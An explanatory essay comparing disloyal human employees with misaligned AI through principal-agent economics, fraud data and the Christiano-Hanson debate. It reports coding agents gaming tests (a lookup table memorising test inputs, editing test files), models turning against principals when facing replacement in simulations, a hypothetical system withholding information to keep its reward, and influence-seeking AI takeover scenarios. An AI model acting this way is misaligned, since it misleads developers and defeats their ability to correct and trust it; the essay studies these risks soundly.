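# Misaligned superhuman AI and misaligned human agents: how capability changes the risk

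## In what sense are a disloyal employee and a misaligned AI the same problem?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, who has some discretion over how to do it and whose aims differ from the principal's. Economists developed the idea to describe employees, managers and contractors. AI researchers have since applied it to AI systems, using "misalignment" to mean the difference between what a system pursues and what people want from it. The term applies equally well to a disloyal employee.

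The salesperson's employer judges her by how many products she sells. Wells Fargo, the American bank, managed its retail division by sales volume. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020), the sales goals led thousands of employees to open accounts without customers' consent, sometimes with forged signatures, and to sell products of little or no value to the buyer. People inside the bank called this "gaming". The SEC, the US securities regulator, wrote in its order against the bank that employees made some of these sales believing that the customer did not need the account and would not use it.

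In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents (language models with tools for writing, running and revising code) 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could see and run. A hidden set of tests combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. On a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests put both into a single query. One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run), produced a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs, an example of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

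In both cases the principal rewarded a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing wanted, and got the proxy.

### What the principal cannot see, and what it costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages another person to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. People also delegate decisions to AI systems and leave them discretion in making those decisions, although an AI system is not a person and does not sign a contract.

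Two gaps in the principal's knowledge make delegation risky. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does. A branch manager sees how many accounts were opened but not the conversations that led to them, and a developer sees that every test passed but does not read the code. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the agent knows something, often about itself, that the principal does not know when delegating the work. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, trace the information gap in AI systems to material the agent has read and its supervisor has not, learned parameters that nobody can easily interpret, and reasoning the supervisor never sees.

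The Wells Fargo case is messier than the textbook version because the top managers of the retail division knew about the gaming as early as 2002 and played it down to the bank's board. The conduct was hidden from the board and the customers, but not from the managers who set the targets. Those managers were themselves agents, and what they kept from the board was also hidden information.

Agency loss is the value a principal loses because the agent does not act exactly as the principal would wish. Jensen and Meckling use a broader category, agency costs, which they divide into three. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding costs are the resources the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure compensation for bad conduct, as when a salesperson agrees to repay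 commission on accounts that customers cancel. Residual loss is what the principal still loses after both, and it corresponds to agency loss. Eliminating it would cost money, so a sensible principal stops paying for more monitoring once another dollar of it saves less than a dollar of loss. An agent with somewhat wrong aims can therefore be well worth employing despite these costs.

Monitoring has an easy counterpart in the coding case, where somebody writes hidden tests or reads the code. Bonding is harder to match because a coding system has nothing of its own to stake. If the company that sells the system offers a warranty, the company is the agent doing the bonding.

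Agency rent is what the agent gains, beyond the least it would work for, because the principal cannot see all it knows and does. Some invented figures show where it comes from. Suppose a salesperson can find out what a customer needs at a cost to herself of $20 in effort, and that she would accept any pay that covers the effort. If she does it, the customer is still content a year later with probability 0.8, and if she does not, with probability 0.4. An employer who could watch her would pay $20. An employer who sees only whether the customer stayed content, and who cannot fine her when things go badly, must offer a bonus *b* for a content customer that makes the effort worth her while:

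0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 50.

Her expected pay is then 0.8 × $50 = $40, twice the cost of her effort, and the extra $20 is her rent. A coding system draws no wage, so rent in this simple form has no obvious AI equivalent, and the entire loss in the compiler case comes from the work itself.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

The natural remedy is to write down what one wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts with the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align even a completely selfish agent, but in practice nobody can write one. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to obtain a high score, the reward function serves as the contract. It assigns a value to each action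 in each state, but it is reliable only in the circumstances the designer had in mind.

Almost all the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to AI rewards. Contract drafters and reward designers cannot foresee everything, and anticipating problems takes effort. Drafters leave out terms that no court could verify, such as "the customer needed this account", and designers similarly leave out goals that nobody yet knows how to turn into a learnable signal. Some gaps are deliberate because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more, and designers likewise plan to revise a reward after seeing its results. Other gaps are strategic. A party with private information may not mention a contingency because raising it would reveal that information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a possible AI version, in which a system predicts that people will rewrite its reward and withholds information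 to preserve the current one.

That last case requires what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a strongly strategic system, one that could manipulate people, alter its hardware or rewrite its own reward. Ordinary problems require far less. Wherever the stated reward diverges from what people value, the system and its designer each do well by their own measure in ways that leave the other somewhat worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems weakly strategic, and the lookup table is an example.

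A result from contract theory is relevant to both disloyal employees and misaligned AI. When an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, strong incentives on the measured task distort work on the other, so the principal may do better by weakening those incentives. Wells Fargo, by contrast, kept its sales goals in place for well over a decade.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, however, mainly stress that law and custom fill the gaps in a human contract but not in a reward function. A bank, for example, doesn't need a clause against forging signatures. They propose research on AI systems that could supply implied terms the way people do. This would be a partial remedy at best, since thousands of Wells Fargo employees broke the implied terms of their contracts, but it would still spare designers from having to list every prohibition.

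### Where the goals come from

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a key difference between employees and AI systems is that people have inherent values, whereas an AI system has only the objective that people program into it. On this account, an AI system becomes misaligned because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. LaCroix adds that between people, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. A principal who sees everything can write a contract that brings a selfish agent into line, while one who doesn't may have problems even with an agent who shares all her aims. With an AI system, LaCroix holds, a wrong objective can be enough to cause a problem. This seems to understate the role of hidden information. A developer who could see everything the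 system did and would do could correct the objective, much as an employer could amend the contract.

"Programmed" also overstates what developers control. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that today's systems get their goals through machine learning and that those goals are opaque. Developers write the training signal but cannot be sure what the finished system optimises. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it would also suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. It's hard to attribute that suggestion to a badly drafted objective, since nobody had drafted an objective resembling it.

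Researchers disagree about whether training also produces something like self-interest. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees limited though growing evidence of it, and thinks that AI agents often fail for lack of competence where human agents fail for lack of the right motivation. Rauba and colleagues call the evidence of misaligned behaviour extensive, and point to models that turned against their principals when faced with replacement. Those settings were simulated, so the results are good evidence that the behaviour can occur but not of how often it does. The dispute may matter little for the size of the loss, because a goal that came from training does the same damage as one that came from self-interest if the agent acts on it in the same way. The goal's origin matters mainly for remedies, since an employer can choose among applicants and pay them, while a developer can retrain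 the system.

Kolt's distinction between competence and motivation matters more for interpreting the evidence. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may come from an agent that gamed the tests or from one that could do no better. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, which probably overcounts it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) follows a sharper design suggested by *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark. Each task has five tests, one of which contradicts the specification, so a correct program cannot pass them all. An agent counts as cheating if it edits the test file or if its program passes the contradictory test, and lack of skill is no longer a likely explanation. The motive is still somewhat uncertain, because the instructions tell the agent to follow the specification but also say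 that the task is accepted when all tests pass, which might confuse a conscientious contractor too. The researchers therefore also record whether the agent mentions the conflict in its final report.

### Accuracy, reach and scale

"Capability" lumps together abilities that may push harm in different directions, and it helps to take them apart.

- **Accuracy** is how well the agent judges facts and consequences. A salesperson with more of it can tell which customers will use an account, and also which ones won't check their statements.
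- **Reach** is the set of actions open to the agent, including those the principal has not thought of. Some Wells Fargo employees altered customers' contact details so that the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys. It's unlikely that whoever set the sales goals had this in mind.
- **Scale** is how much work the agent can do, through speed, endurance and number of copies. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, two models got through 240 coding episodes in a single day for $20.56, or less than nine cents each.

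An agent is superhuman in a given domain when it is more capable there than the people who direct and check it. A middling coding system is superhuman to a shop owner who cannot program, but may not be to a senior engineer. Human experts often have the same advantage over their clients. Kolt gives the example of a company that cannot tell whether an outside engineer complied with safety standards. That company can hire a second engineer to check, but if an agent is more capable than every available person, there is no equally capable human to hire.

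In late 2026, AI systems are superhuman in some domains and depend on people in others, sometimes within the same job. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, a problem that had largely been thought intractable, according to LaCroix, who credits part of the success to a narrow target that is easy to formalise. Results in programming are more mixed. In a May 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, coding agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, even when the task was an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. Judged by those tests alone, nearly all the programs would have looked finished. Such agents write more code than any developer can review, which makes them superhuman in scale, but their accuracy lagged well behind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible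 ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer systems may well do better. People still wrote the specifications.

Now keep the wrong goal constant. The agent pursues a pass on every visible test and is indifferent to everything else.

If a coding agent that aims only to pass a compiler's tests has very little accuracy, it fails them, the developer notices, and an afternoon is lost. If it is more accurate, it finds that a lookup table of the expected outputs will pass, and the developer may ship a compiler that doesn't work. If it is more accurate still, building a real compiler might become the easiest way to pass, which would reduce the harm without improving the agent's goal. Or the agent might get better at judging which shortcuts a reviewer will miss.

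An agent's access changes the kind of harm it can do. An agent that can only write code can at worst deliver a useless program. If it can also edit the test file, a passing result is no longer evidence that the program works. If it has a network connection, it could also do damage outside the project. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* ran its agents' code in disposable containers with no network access, on the grounds that a test environment for reward hacking should not become a target for attack.

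When a reviewer can check only a fixed amount of work, undetected flaws can grow faster than output. Suppose a developer reads 10,000 lines of an agent's code a week and fixes every flaw she reads, and the agent leaves one flaw per 1,000 lines. If the agent writes 20,000 lines a week, ten flaws get past her. If it writes 100,000, ninety do, so a fivefold increase in output produces a ninefold increase in undetected flaws. At still larger volumes, the two grow roughly in proportion because she reads almost none of the code.

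### The question

With misalignment held fixed, does expected harm rise, fall or merely scale as capability grows? Expected harm is the sum of each bad outcome's probability times its size. It merely scales if it grows in proportion to the work done, so that an agent with ten times the output does ten times the damage and the harm per unit of work stays the same. It rises if it grows faster than the work, and falls if it grows more slowly, even if the total goes up. The record of real organisations is relevant to how much of the harm ordinary checks can absorb, and formal results on proxies are relevant to when a small difference in goals causes a large loss.

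The condition that misalignment is fixed excludes some familiar worries. LaCroix's scaling hypothesis, for instance, is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, reach more settings and affect a wider range of people. That may be right, but it concerns how misaligned the agent will be, and the harm from a given misalignment could still rise or fall as capability grows. A mathematical model can hold the goal constant by assumption, but experiments on AI systems rarely can, because a more capable system has usually also been trained differently. When Zhao and colleagues find a smaller gap in stronger models, either difference could be the cause.

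## How much harm do misaligned human agents do, and what limits it?

The fullest record of what agents take from their principals covers occupational fraud, in which people misuse their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Very large cases pull the mean loss up to $1,457,000, and one case in five cost at least $1 million.

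Each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which pushes the sample's losses up. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, which may be larger or smaller than the rest. So $104,000 is a fair guide to the loss in an investigator's biggest recent case, but not to what the average dishonest employee takes.

ACFE also publishes a much-quoted estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, or more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. This estimate comes from a survey of opinion, not from accounts. An earlier edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), explains that the survey asked fraud examiners what share of revenue they believed a typical organisation loses, and took the median answer. Examiners may well overestimate how common fraud is because they spend their working lives on it. The median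 answer was also 5% in 2018 and 2024, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

The case data are more useful for comparing one kind of perpetrator with another.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median months before detection | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 | $20,700 |
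| One person | $55,000 | 12 | $4,600 |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 | $27,000 |

The median loss from a fraud by an owner or executive is 9.5 times the median loss from one by an ordinary employee. Executives take money about 3.3 times as fast and go undetected about 2.9 times as long, so speed and concealment contribute roughly equally. Both differences are consistent with executives having more reach, since they can approve payments and overrule people who question them. But executives also control more money. ACFE does not report how much each perpetrator could have taken, so we can't tell from the table whether harm grows faster than responsibility.

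### How much corporate fraud goes undetected?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the five big accounting firms of its day and the auditor of Enron, an American company at the centre of an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for hidden problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar frauds.

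The argument needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud at the same rate as other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches is then a simple ratio:

detection rate = (frauds found per company among other firms' clients) ÷ (frauds found per company among Andersen's former clients)

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients, which had come under extra scrutiny, with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only frauds that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before the end of November 2001, so the managers involved could not have anticipated the scrutiny. They estimated that between 29% and 52% of frauds are normally detected, depending on how fraud is defined. Their best estimate, from the two definitions covering the frauds that auditors are best placed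 to detect, is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which means that about two in three frauds normally go undetected.

In an average year, 3.4% of large US public companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that get caught, gives an estimate that about 10% of these companies are committing securities fraud in any year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

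The assumption of equal fraud rates holds up fairly well. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000, and investigators caught the two groups at similar rates from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false, but this error makes the estimate of fraud conservative. If scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, the true detection rate is below one third and the true rate of fraud is above 10%. A more serious weakness is that "fraud" here means alleged fraud. Companies settle these cases before a verdict, so no court establishes intent. In addition, one of the two definitions of fraud behind the best estimate rests on only 21 cases.

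Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using loss figures from earlier studies, which were 25% of a company's equity value for a detected fraud and 11% for an undetected one. About a third of frauds are detected, so the average loss is 0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 11%, or about 16% per fraud. With one company in ten committing fraud, the annual cost is 1.6% of the value of all US public companies, which came to $830 billion in 2021.

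Investors still entrust their savings to company managers despite losses this large. The losses also help show how much monitoring is worth buying. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron to tighten financial reporting, cost companies about $19.9 billion a year in compliance. Dyck and colleagues calculate that, with annual fraud losses of $254 billion in 2004, the law would pay for itself if it prevented about one fraud in ten.

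### Experts who know more than their clients

An executive who commits fraud has to hide it, but a dishonest estate agent, mechanic or dentist may not have to hide anything, because the client can watch the whole job and still not know whether it was the right one. Economists call such services credence goods. The expert is more capable than the client from the start, so these markets resemble the case of a superhuman agent more closely than executive fraud does.

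Estate agents provide a test of how much harm misaligned interests do, because they sometimes sell their own houses, and then the agent and the owner are the same person. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) found that, after controlling for many housing characteristics, houses owned by agents sold for about 3.7% more than others and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. The study covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, of which about 3,300 were agents' own homes, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*

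The commission explains why an agent would sell a client's house too soon. According to NBER, the seller pays 6% of the price, but the selling agent typically keeps only 1.5% after the other agent and both firms take their shares. On a $300,000 house, holding out for another 3.7% would bring in $11,100, of which the owner would keep about $10,400 and the agent about $167. The agent would have to show the house for another week and a half to earn that $167. If the agent instead advises the client to take the early offer, the client loses more than sixty times as much as the agent does.

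Levitt and Syverson also report that the distortion grew with the agent's information advantage. National Real Estate Forum (2017), a property podcast, gives the example of an estate of near-identical houses, where a seller can tell what a house is worth from the prices the neighbours' houses sold for.

The average gap of 3.7% could instead arise because agents own houses that are better in ways sales records miss, or because they are in less of a hurry to move. But neither explains as easily why the gap is wider where clients know less. Han and Hong (2014) cite another study, by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, which also found that agents' own homes took longer to sell and sold for more.

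A field experiment can vary the client's knowledge directly, as *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) did in Athens. In the researchers' account for Oxford University Press (2013), five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes, in groups of three, rotating through different roles. One passenger played a local and named only the destination. Another said that he did not know the city and asked whether the driver knew the way. A third also signalled ignorance of the local tariffs.

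In a study by Balafoutas and colleagues, taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. When the passenger seemed not to know the tariffs, the probability of a manipulated bill rose by about fifteen percentage points. The passenger's apparent wealth seemed to make no difference.

In both markets, a larger knowledge gap went with a larger loss. The taxi result is the stronger evidence because the researchers decided which passengers would seem ignorant. Neither study shows whether the loss grows in proportion to the gap or faster. In Athens, the gap widened because the passenger seemed to know less, while the driver's knowledge of the city stayed the same. A driver who learns a quicker route also widens the gap, but he may take that route to get his passenger there sooner. The loss is only part of the effect that an expert's knowledge has on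 the client. Han and Hong note that over 80% of home buyers and sellers use a licensed agent, so most apparently think the service is worth its price, though some may not know about the 3.7%.

### Nick Leeson and Barings

Nick Leeson, an employee of Barings, ruined what was then London's oldest merchant bank. In 1992 the bank sent him, aged 25, to Singapore to run a small subsidiary that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. He managed both the traders and the back office, which recorded and settled their trades. Banks normally separate these jobs so that the people who confirm a trade have no stake in it.

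That summer he opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for minor trading errors. Early on, he used it to hide a loss from a junior colleague's mistake, and then to hide his own losses. At his request, a computer consultant removed the account from most of the reports sent to London.

He took larger positions to win the money back, and sold options to cover the shortage of cash. Selling an option brings in a fee immediately but obliges the seller to pay out if the market moves far enough. Officially, he was making nearly riskless trades, buying and selling the same contracts in Singapore and Osaka to profit from small differences in price. Because the losses were hidden, his other accounts made him look like a star trader, and the bank's London office sent him the money he asked for. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that he give up control of the back office, but nobody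 made him do it.

On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe. Japanese shares fell, and Leeson's options began to lose heavily. Hoping shares would recover, he bought tens of thousands of futures contracts on the Nikkei, the main Japanese share index. Futures exchanges require traders to cover their losses in cash every day, so he needed more and more money, and Barings' London office kept sending it. On 23 February he fled Singapore. Barings collapsed three days later, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1 and took on its liabilities. A Singapore court later sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

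The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse of Barings, found that the hidden loss grew from £2 million at the end of 1992 to £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million at the end of 1994. By the end of February 1995 it was £827 million, more than Barings' entire capital, and three quarters of it had built up in the last eight weeks.

Leeson was not an especially capable trader. He judged the market poorly, and someone with better judgment and the same disregard for the rules might have lost less or even made money. His access set him apart, because he could trade, record his own trades and draw on the parent bank's cash. Futures also let him control very large positions with small deposits. He did not want to harm Barings, but he hid a loss it badly needed to know about in order to keep his job and reputation.

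### What kept the losses down

Leeson is famous partly because such cases are rare. Most dishonest agents do far less damage, and several limits seem to be at work.

A person's hours and skill limit how much harm they can do. The false accounts at Wells Fargo took thousands of employees to produce, and an Athens taxi driver can overcharge only the passengers in his own cab. ACFE found a median loss of $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. A firm with 10,000 staff has far more to steal, so its losses should be many times higher if the money available set the limit. Better controls at large firms probably explain part of this, but there also seems to be a limit to how much one person, or a few, can divert and conceal.

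**Accomplices.** Firms divide up jobs so that a theft needs at least two people. People acting alone still committed 51% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, but dividing up jobs may keep thefts small. The median lone fraudster took $55,000, compared with $324,000 for groups of three or more. ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls together. This is only a correlation, and bigger opportunities may attract bigger groups. Still, recruiting a helper is risky because the helper may talk. Leeson needed no accomplice among the people who checked his trades because he supervised them.

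Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. In organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report, the median fraud lasted 11 months and the median loss was $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 elsewhere. Organisations that set up hotlines probably differ in other ways too, so the hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

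Colleagues can often notice signs of fraud. ACFE's examiners said that 39% of perpetrators had been living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. Such signs are easier to see in hindsight, and many honest people have money troubles. But an employee who steals usually wants to spend the money, and colleagues can notice the spending without seeing the accounts. This check also relies on colleagues being separate people with their own interests, and many copies of one AI system may not be separate in this way.

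**Dismissal and conviction.** Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72% ended in a conviction, so roughly four in ten of all cases did. Seniority gives some protection. Organisations dismissed 52% of owners and executives who committed fraud, compared with 75% of ordinary employees. They gave no internal punishment to 12% of owners and executives, compared with 2% of everyone below them.

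Punishment often doesn't get the money back, and 56% of the victims recovered nothing. Dismissal does end the loss, and a typical fraud in the survey cost another $9,400 for every month it continued. It is harder to tell how far the threat of prison deters people, because a survey of frauds contains only the people it failed to deter. The threat also depends on courts being willing to convict. ACFE accepts only cases in which somebody completed an investigation and was reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore leaves out agents powerful enough to prevent an investigation, and it provides little evidence about those who go further, as in a coup. Whether punishment would matter to an AI system is a separate question.

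**Career concerns.** People who hope for a promotion or another job have a reason to protect their reputation. Only 4% of the perpetrators had a previous fraud conviction, and 85% had no known record of workplace discipline for fraud. This could be because employers turn away known offenders, or because most offenders had not been caught before.

Ambition can also increase the harm. ACFE found excessive internal pressure to perform in 16% of cases of financial statement fraud (the falsification of a company's published accounts), compared with 5% of all cases. Leeson kept his losses secret because admitting them would have ended his career at Barings.

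**Conscience** may be the most important limit, and it is the hardest to measure. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* states that only a small fraction of the world's 3.55 billion workers will ever commit occupational fraud. That is very plausible, but ACFE doesn't measure it, and a workforce that was only afraid of getting caught would look much like an honest one.

In the Athens experiment, taxi drivers had an opportunity to cheat and little to fear. A passenger who did not know the tariffs was unlikely to notice a manipulated bill, and the driver would probably never see him again. Yet Balafoutas and colleagues estimate that the passenger's ignorance led to a manipulated bill in only about one ride in seven. Some of the drivers who charged the proper fare may have worried about a complaint, but others probably did so because they thought it was right.

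## Does economic theory say that a smarter agent is worse for its principal?

The Athens taxi experiment varied what the passengers knew but not how skilled the drivers were. An economic model can vary only the agent's ability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, disagree about what the existing models imply for AI.

### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a catastrophe that starts with people using AI to pursue easily measured proxies for what they want, rather than with one AI system suddenly overpowering everybody. Persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easy to measure, so a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check whether it worked. Christiano expects machine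 learning to widen this gap. A police force with powerful AI might drive down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors who want to do good might end up surrounded by advisers who only convince them that they have. For a while people notice the flawed proxies and fix them, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to follow, and their attempts to fix it rely on proxies too.

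The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training searches a huge number of possible policies (rules for choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such policies, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. These systems would behave well as long as that served their ends. Good behaviour might stop serving them once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack could set off such a failure.

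The part about proxies is more relevant to how capability affects a fixed misalignment, because the proxy stays the same while the system gets better at satisfying it. The part about influence is mostly a claim about which goals training will produce.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson interprets the scenario as agents failing their principals, and argues that it doesn't fit what economists know about such failures.

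Hanson starts from the idea that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to how much people do through agents. When people do twice as much and get about twice the value, they also lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and the agents collect about twice the rent. More capable AI would then increase gains and losses together, and people would still gain overall. Christiano's scenario, as Hanson understands it, requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before.

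Economists have found many things that make agency problems harder. Hanson mentions hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. He does not list intelligence. He says that smarter agents are no more troublesome *all else equal*, and this qualification matters because a more capable AI system might well be harder to monitor or replace and better at coordinating.

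Hanson's next premise is that the standard models already contain extremely smart agents. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the agent picks the action that gives it the highest expected payoff and can always opt out without penalty. This agent never makes a mistake, yet Hanson says the rents and losses in such models are typically modest.

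Perfect rationality in the model is a narrow ability. The agent chooses flawlessly from a list of actions that the economist has written down, but it never thinks of an action that isn't on the list. The principal is usually just as rational and knows the same list, so she can work out how the agent will respond to any contract. The model also lets her decline to hire anyone, so its assumptions guarantee that delegation cannot leave her worse off in expectation.

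Hanson also gives an informal example, in which a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, must find people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing a more capable minister, or would suffer if all the available ministers became more capable. He suspects the opposite. Christiano objected that the neighbouring king can hire brilliant ministers too. To keep up, the child must defer to advisers on matters the child no longer understands, and gradually loses influence to them. This shows that a choice that is sensible for each ruler might leave all of them with less control. It doesn't show that a smart minister is a bad choice for the child, who might do even worse with a stupid one.

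Hanson therefore concludes that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases in the literature, which he counted at 234,000 papers. He adds that even if AI agency problems were severe, that wouldn't justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details. That last point is now dated, since companies sell AI agents and researchers can study them directly.

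### A model in which capability helps

A simple model makes the best case for Hanson. Suppose that the right decision, *x*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be the share of a budget that a project deserves. The principal doesn't know *x*, and her loss is the square of the distance between the decision and *x*. If she decides for herself, she does best to choose one half, and her expected loss is the variance of *x*:

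1/12 ≈ 0.083.

An agent knows more about *x* but wants something slightly different. It aims at *x* + *b*, where *b* is a constant bias, and it misses its target by a random error that averages zero and has variance *s*. If the principal leaves the decision to the agent, her expected loss is

E[(*b* + error)²] = *b*² + *s*.

The bias stands for misalignment, and a lower *s* means greater accuracy. The table shows the principal's expected loss for three biases and three levels of accuracy. If she decides alone, her expected loss is 0.083.

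| Bias *b* | Loss if *s* = 0.05 | Loss if *s* = 0.02 | Loss if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With a bias of 0.1, replacing a mediocre judge (*s* = 0.05) with a perfect one cuts the principal's loss from 0.06 to 0.01, even though the share caused by misalignment rises from a sixth to all of it. The principal can also tolerate more misalignment in a more accurate judge. She should use the mediocre judge only if the bias is below about 0.18, whereas delegating to a perfect judge fails only when *b*² exceeds 1/12, or a bias of about 0.29.

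*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask the agent for information and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The twelve-year-old is uncertain about nearly everything a kingdom needs, which strengthens the case for delegating.

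The simple model also reproduces Hanson's proportional scaling. An agent that makes a thousand such decisions causes a thousand times the loss but also saves the principal a thousand times as much.

However, the principal needs to know roughly how biased the agent is. If she thinks the bias is 0.1 and it is really 0.4, she will delegate and lose at least 0.16 however accurate the agent is. That is nearly twice what she would lose by deciding with no information. The model also keeps the loss small by letting the agent do nothing except choose one number.

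### Carlier and Davidson's answer

Carlier and Davidson consulted Christiano, Hanson and several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against the AI scenarios.

Carlier and Davidson deal with Christiano's scenario by separating the agent's work from what happens afterwards. Christiano told them that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents, not unusually high ones, and to become collectively richer, so that people, previously the only superpower, would have a competitor. People would also be richer in absolute terms unless a conflict broke out, much as China's growth makes Americans richer unless the two countries fight. The large loss comes later, from what the AI systems do with their accumulated wealth and influence. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee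 who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer. A model of whether employees work or shirk would not include the employer's loss.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people could not later undo this delegation, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them.

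This answer protects the scenario from Hanson's objection, but if the rents are ordinary and people are getting richer, then delegation is still worthwhile while the work is going on, despite the proxies. Carlier and Davidson admit that Hanson's reading was reasonable, because the original post suggested that things would get worse in absolute terms. They also mention a doubt from Ben Garfinkel, who has written about AI risk arguments. He points out that people have used more proxies and optimised them harder since the industrial revolution, and life has generally improved.

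The answer also makes the size of the rents very important. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of what AI systems earn could go to their owners, so rents are what would make the systems themselves rich. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI makes tasks more complex or harder to monitor. Competition would lower them, since copying an AI system is far easier than training another person. Carlier and Davidson don't say which effect would be larger, but they think new models could help answer this.

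They take quite a different view of a second scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, a single system suddenly becomes much more capable and pursues a badly chosen goal in a way its designers never anticipated. The disaster happens while the agent is doing the job, so it does count as an agency loss. But most economists assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out this disaster.

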